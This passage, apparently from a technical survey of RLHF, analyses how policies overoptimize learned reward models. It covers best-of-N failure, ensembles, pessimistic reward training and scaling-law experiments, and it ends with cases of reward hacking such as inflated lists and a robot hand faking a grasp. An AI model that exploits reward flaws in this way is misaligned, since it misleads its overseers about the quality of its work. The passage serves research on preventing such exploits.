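At DPO's usual setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO helps when the penalty is weak or training is long, as the theory suggests, but it did not reach a clearly higher peak. The same $\beta$ also keeps χPO's policy closer to the reference than DPO's, so comparisons at equal $\beta$ favour χPO. These results come from one small model on one task, and χPO still lost eight points after four passes at the standard $\beta$.

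The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that every response has a single reward. Real preferences may be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, a natural goal is a policy that does well against every opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering only this policy is not enough to learn it, even with only two candidate preference models. Learning it also requires information about how it fares against strong opponents, which the data may not cover.

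### An imitation loss as the pessimistic term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, took an adversarial route closer to ATAC. For each policy, an adversary chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look bad relative to a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}(r).$$

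Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. The learned policy's suboptimality relative to any comparator policy covered by the data shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

Solving this game directly would be impractical for a language model. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the reward function comes first and the policy responds. For a fixed $r$, let $\pi_r$ be the best KL-regularized policy. The identity behind DPO gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+Z$, where $Z$ is the constant for each prompt and also the highest regularized value that any policy can reach. The bracket in the objective then becomes

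$$\mathbb{E}[Z]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Minimizing it makes the baseline's responses as likely as possible, which is ordinary imitation. These responses can be the preferred ones in the data. The final method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), adds this imitation loss to DPO's loss.

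An example with three responses shows what the extra term does. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and in the only comparison, people prefer the first to the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives these two responses, so it reaches its minimum whenever the second has probability 0. The policy may then give the third response half the time. The extra term, which imitates the preferred response, moves all the probability to the first.

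The swap requires a convex class of reward functions, and neural networks don't form one. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without convexity, using the same two prompts as in their lower bound for DPO. The two candidate reward functions differ only in the rewards they give responses 1 and 2. The reference model's responses are therefore equally likely under both candidates, so the imitation term cannot favour either. The learner picks one and optimizes for it, whereas in the original game the policy would have to do well under both. RPO outperformed DPO on the standard chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, but the theorem for the adversarial game does not explain this result for a neural network.

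χPO's guarantee requires the compared responses to come from the reference policy, whereas public preference datasets often contain responses from other models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes the need to know their source. It trains an ensemble of DPO models, each on a different part of the data, converts each policy into a reward estimate, and uses the lowest estimate for each response. This resembles the minimum over critics in SAC-N. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead trains the reward model to predict a distribution of rewards, from which it derives a single effective reward for the usual KL objective. One of its two derivations takes the worst case over nearby distributions with a KL penalty. For a Gaussian distribution, this subtracts a multiple of the variance from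 the mean, whereas a confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation.

### Choosing among sampled responses

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model only to select responses. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It works well for moderate $N$ and gets worse when $N$ is large.

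Suppose 10% of the responses are correct, with a true reward of 1 and a learned reward of 0.9. Another 0.1% are wrong but have a learned reward of 1. The rest are also wrong and have a learned reward of 0. Best-of-$N$ returns a correct response if the sample contains at least one correct response and none of the overrated ones:

| $N$ | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
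| Correct | 10% | 65% | 93% | 90% | 37% | 0% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that captures both effects. If $N$ is large enough relative to the comparator's coverage coefficient, then up to a constant factor

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}})-J(\hat\pi_N) \lesssim \frac{R\,C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second rises because best-of-$N$ can make any response up to $N$ times as likely as under the reference policy, so its coverage coefficient can be as large as $N$. With the best choice of $N$, the loss scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and in the worst case this method can do no better. The optimal rate is $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring other factors.

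Their corrected rule, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$. That policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $w(y)=\max\{0,(\hat r(x,y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ responses and find the $\lambda$ for which their average weight is 1.
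2. Go through a second batch of $N$ responses in order, accepting each with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M$ is the largest possible weight.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one further sample if the algorithm accepts none.

In the example with $\beta=0.05$, $\lambda$ is about 0.41. The algorithm accepts a correct response with probability 0.83, always accepts an overrated one and never accepts any other. Since correct responses are 100 times as common as overrated ones, about 99% of the accepted responses are correct. Raising $N$ doesn't change this, because the algorithm stops at the first response it accepts instead of searching the whole batch for the highest reward. For any $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.09, at least 98% of the accepted responses are correct.

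Huang and colleagues prove that for any $\beta$, once $N$ is large enough, the loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\varepsilon^2}+\beta\,C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

This is the earlier chi-squared bound, and with the best $\beta$ it matches a lower bound for all methods up to a constant factor. The method needs roughly $R/\beta$ samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL-regularized policy in the same way can take $e^{R/\beta}$ samples. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, $R/\beta$ is 20 and $e^{R/\beta}$ is about 485 million.

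The experiments used three sets of maths and science questions, four reward models and $N=8{,}192$. With Phi-3-Mini as the language model, the corrected rule had the higher average accuracy in 8 of 12 comparisons, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was on school maths problems with the weakest reward model, where best-of-$N$ lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unaided model and the corrected rule raised it by 0.9%. Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for their own rule but kept $N$ fixed for best-of-$N$, which favours the corrected rule. They also suspect that right-or-wrong questions suit best-of-$N$. On such questions, the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which makes best-of-$N$ nearly optimal if the developer tunes $N$.

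A different correction keeps best-of-$N$ and lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts random network distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The prediction error is usually larger on unfamiliar inputs, so online RL uses it as an exploration bonus, while this method uses it as a penalty. The paper proves that the penalty improves on best-of-$N$ for linear and two-layer networks, in a simplified setting that it explicitly does not present as a realistic model of language or rewards.

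Pessimism can also discard too much when it scores each response separately. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies a rule that scores each response by its lowest reward under any reward function consistent with the data. In one example, the rule finds a good response in a modest pool of candidates. In another, no response is good under all of these reward functions, so both candidates score 0 and the rule cannot choose between them. Scoring each option separately showed the same weakness in the clinic's choice between drugs A and B.

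## Pessimism about learned reward models: the experiments

Measuring how much a policy loses by trusting a learned reward requires knowing the true reward, but collecting human judgements throughout training is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of the human judges. Later tests of pessimism have often copied this design.

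### Gold and proxy rewards

In their experiments, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defines true quality. They use it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as better. They then train a smaller "proxy" reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they maximize the proxy score of a language model's responses, using either best-of-$N$ sampling or PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and track the gold score as they do so.

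With both methods, the gold score first rises and then falls as the proxy score keeps rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, the gold score closely follows

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For example, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ put the peak at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it to 25 nats. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-$N$ formula passed a real test. They chose it using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

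Larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaks higher and at a larger divergence. More comparisons also help, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

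Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, which is a failure of coverage. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then a response with a higher proxy score still has a higher true reward on average, by half the difference in proxy score.

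They also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The finding fits the theory, in which the KL penalty is a weak form of pessimism.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The RL curve also describes methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

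Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a simple law for the effect of the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. The data therefore clearly show diminishing returns, but only weakly favor $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$.

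Their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, so the learner can do no better than the best response in the comparisons. If every response could answer every prompt, this would limit the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from about $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$, an increase of 37% from 500 times as much data. The theory explains why the peak rises so slowly but not why quality falls beyond it, because its proxy is the exact expected reward given the data, and maximizing that never lowers the true reward on average.

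Another option is to collect new comparisons on the policy's own responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their RL curve that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds should add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, up to some maximum $k$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold model to test repeated retraining. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

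### Penalties from reward model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, applied the ensemble idea from Q-learning to this setup. They trained five proxies on the same data, with different random seeds, and combined their scores $r_1,\dots,r_5$ in three ways:

- **Mean:** the average score, which includes no pessimism.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
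- **Variance penalty:** the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the main proxies 44 million. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran a version with a random 25% of the labels flipped.

In best-of-$N$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Neither pessimistic rule showed any overoptimization, but the mean did with noisy labels. In PPO training, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its performance.

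With noisy labels, the variance penalty largely stopped the policy from moving towards responses that some proxies overrated. During PPO training, the variance among the five proxies' scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy maximized their mean, but by only about 20% when it maximized the penalized score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Their scores differed much more on responses from an optimized policy, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

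Diversity in pretraining therefore made a better ensemble. On summarizing Reddit posts with best-of-$N$, the policy's summaries beat the initial model's 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run and 90% with five that did not. Both ensembles used the mean score, which usually did as well as the more cautious rules or better. Taking the lowest score was generally worse. Most of the benefit in these experiments came from averaging out errors, and pessimism added little. Coste and colleagues may have found a larger role for pessimism because their proxies were much smaller and a quarter of their labels were wrong.

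Taking the lowest score also causes a problem, because comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. One model may score every response to a prompt 3 points higher than the others do. This doesn't affect its preferences, but its score will almost never be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each comparison close to zero.

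### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues could see failures in the outputs even with the more diverse ensembles. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after RL training, about half of the policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Individual reward models led to the same changes as the ensemble.

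A disagreement penalty cannot detect such errors. Suppose three reward models score three responses, and the variance penalty uses $\lambda=0.5$:

| Response | True reward | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Poor answer that one model overrates | 0 | 4.0, 0.1, −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Poor answer that all three overrate | 0 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

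The mean ranks the second response above the good answer, and both pessimistic rules correct this. All three rules put the third response first. Its scores are each exactly 1 higher than those of the good answer, so the models disagree by the same amount about both, and no value of $\lambda$ can reverse the ranking. The same holds for the formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*,

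$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big),$$

which approaches the mean of the $K$ scores for large $\beta$ and the lowest score for small $\beta$. Adding 1 to every score adds 1 to the result.

Adding more models would not help. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, averaging removes only the independent part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on such an ensemble converges to the optimal policy for the biased average reward. An ensemble of critics has the same weakness if they all learn the same wrong Q-function.

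Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same direction far from their training data, so ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty there. A penalty on distance from the data can help with these errors, but some shared errors lie closer to the data. If the initial model writes lists in 8% of its responses, raising this to 50% and changing nothing else gives a chi-squared divergence of only 2.4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, the average reward error is then at most about 1.8 times the root-mean-square error on the initial model's responses. So if this change alone did serious damage, the reward model would already have to be badly wrong about the initial model's responses.

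### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Ensembles of language models also require a lot of memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as its reason for looking for an uncertainty estimate that needs less of both. A different approach is to build the pessimism into a single reward model.

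Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. Its objective closely resembles ATAC's relative pessimism:

$$\min_r\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi_N}\;J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's value under reward model $r$, $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, and $\Pi_N$ contains the best-of-$N$ policies for all possible reward models. The best policy in this set under $r$ is best-of-$N$ with $r$, so computing the maximum requires sampling but no training. Each step draws 64 responses, finds the one with the highest score and lowers its score relative to a response from the reference policy. The likelihood term keeps the reward model consistent with the comparisons.

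Xu and colleagues tested PET on Reddit summaries with billion-parameter models. The table gives the percentage of summaries from PPO-trained models that a larger language model preferred to human-written ones, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 (9) | 7.2 (193) |
| PET | 36.0 (12) | 40.8 (114) |

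Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a disastrous policy and PET's pessimistic one did not. However, PET's best result was almost the same as the ordinary model's best. The second task was writing positive film reviews, and the true reward was available. PET scored 98.3 on it, and DPO, the best baseline, scored 95.0.

The theorem behind PET covers only best-of-$N$ policies. With $N=64$, these are at most 3.2 nats from the model that generates the samples, while the successful PPO policy was 114 nats from the reference. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the PPO policy's success, an experimental result that needs testing on larger models and more tasks.

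Other methods change the training data or the structure of the reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to find responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low, then uses them as adversarial training examples. These are the errors that a disagreement penalty would catch, so the method can miss errors that both models share. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) address shared biases more directly. Their reward model combines an uncertainty estimate with a sparse set of factors meant to suppress the influence of length and style, and they report substantially less overoptimization.

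### Tests with checkable answers

Maths questions don't need a gold model because a program can check the answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* used them to test its penalty on unfamiliar responses, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each rule when selecting one of 512 responses.

| Rule | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
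| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty, ignoring the reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of responses grew. The penalty prevented most of this decline. But the method in the last row, which ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical response, does nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. Much of the improvement therefore comes from a form of imitation, like choosing the most-played arm in a bandit. Imitation works here because typical answers are more often right than the answers this reward model ranks highest. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that the penalty identifies when the reward is reliable.

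Developers can also train directly on rewards from a program that checks the answer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that RL for language models has moved from preference reward models to such rewards, which allow much longer training. Preference models remain useful where no program can check the answer, as in clinical counselling and creative writing, the two areas the paper studies. During training, a language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. With these penalties, training lasted longer and gave better results on external benchmarks than with the reward model alone.

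This method doesn't rely on disagreement among reward models, so it can catch an error they all share if the language model identifies the habit as bad. It has no lower confidence bound and no guarantee.

Some of the early experiments came from companies that train large models. Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and Eisenstein and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research. But a company's research on a penalty doesn't show that its products use it.

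### A claim that pessimism causes reward hacking

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative offline training leads to more overoptimization during later online training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference. They then trained each policy online against the average score of three small reward models and measured true performance on GSM8K. Their measure of damage rose from 31.1 at $\beta=0.31$ to 43.0 at $\beta=1$ and 145.8 at $\beta=2.38$.

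Three results in increasing order are weak evidence of a trend, because this order would occur one time in six even if $\beta$ had no effect. Yet the paper reports $p<0.05$, and it gives no measure of variation between runs. The weight of the KL penalty during online training is also proportional to $\beta$, so any difference could come from the online phase.

The proposed explanation is that a higher $\beta$ lowers the policy's entropy, making its responses less varied and easier to exploit. But the three policies had nearly equal entropies, between 0.81 and 0.82, while the measured damage differed almost fivefold. The most conservative policy even gained a little entropy during online training.

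The proof also contradicts the proposition, which states that entropy never rises with $\beta$. The derivation in the appendix ends with a derivative that is never negative, meaning that entropy never falls. It also leaves out a term for the reference policy, and with that term included, entropy can rise or fall as $\beta$ increases. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reward favours one of them by 1. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2.38 lowers the entropy if the favoured response is the rarer one and raises it if it is the more common one.

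The damage measure starts from the gap between the two rewards, calculated as the proxy reward minus the true reward after dividing each by the size of its initial value. Sahoo and colleagues say that this gap was mostly negative and interpret this as the proxy overestimating performance, but by their definition a negative gap means that the true reward rose more than the proxy.

For the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell to −3 million. The formula adds about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so an initial accuracy of 0% followed by one of 36% would produce a value of this size. The damage measure ignores negative gaps. The least conservative policy may therefore have the lowest score partly because its first accuracy measurement was zero.

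Offline caution can still hurt performance online, as it did when CQL's performance dropped at the start of online training. Testing whether offline caution also increases overoptimization would require more values of $\beta$, repeated runs and the same online penalty for every policy.

### When the preferences themselves are wrong

In the experiments with gold models, the labels are correct by definition, apart from any noise the experimenters add. Random noise does limited harm. If people prefer the better of two responses 60% of the time and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the better one still wins 55% of comparisons, so enough data will reveal the right order.

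Pessimism may not correct systematic mistakes in human comparisons. Suppose people compare a correct answer with a more confident wrong one 10,000 times and choose the wrong one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer's estimated advantage is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, with a standard error of about 0.02. Subtracting two standard errors still leaves an advantage of 0.36, so a pessimistic learner prefers the wrong answer. More comparisons with the same bias would shrink the standard error and make the learner more certain of that preference.

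None of the methods above corrects this. Ensemble members agree because they learn from the same labels. PET must also fit those labels, and a chi-squared penalty has little effect because the reference policy already gives both answers often. The theorems still hold, but they apply to the reward that explains people's choices, which may differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues list this mismatch as the main limitation of their own design, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A camera angle that shows whether the fingers touch the ball would help with that problem, but a lower confidence bound on the existing judgements would not.
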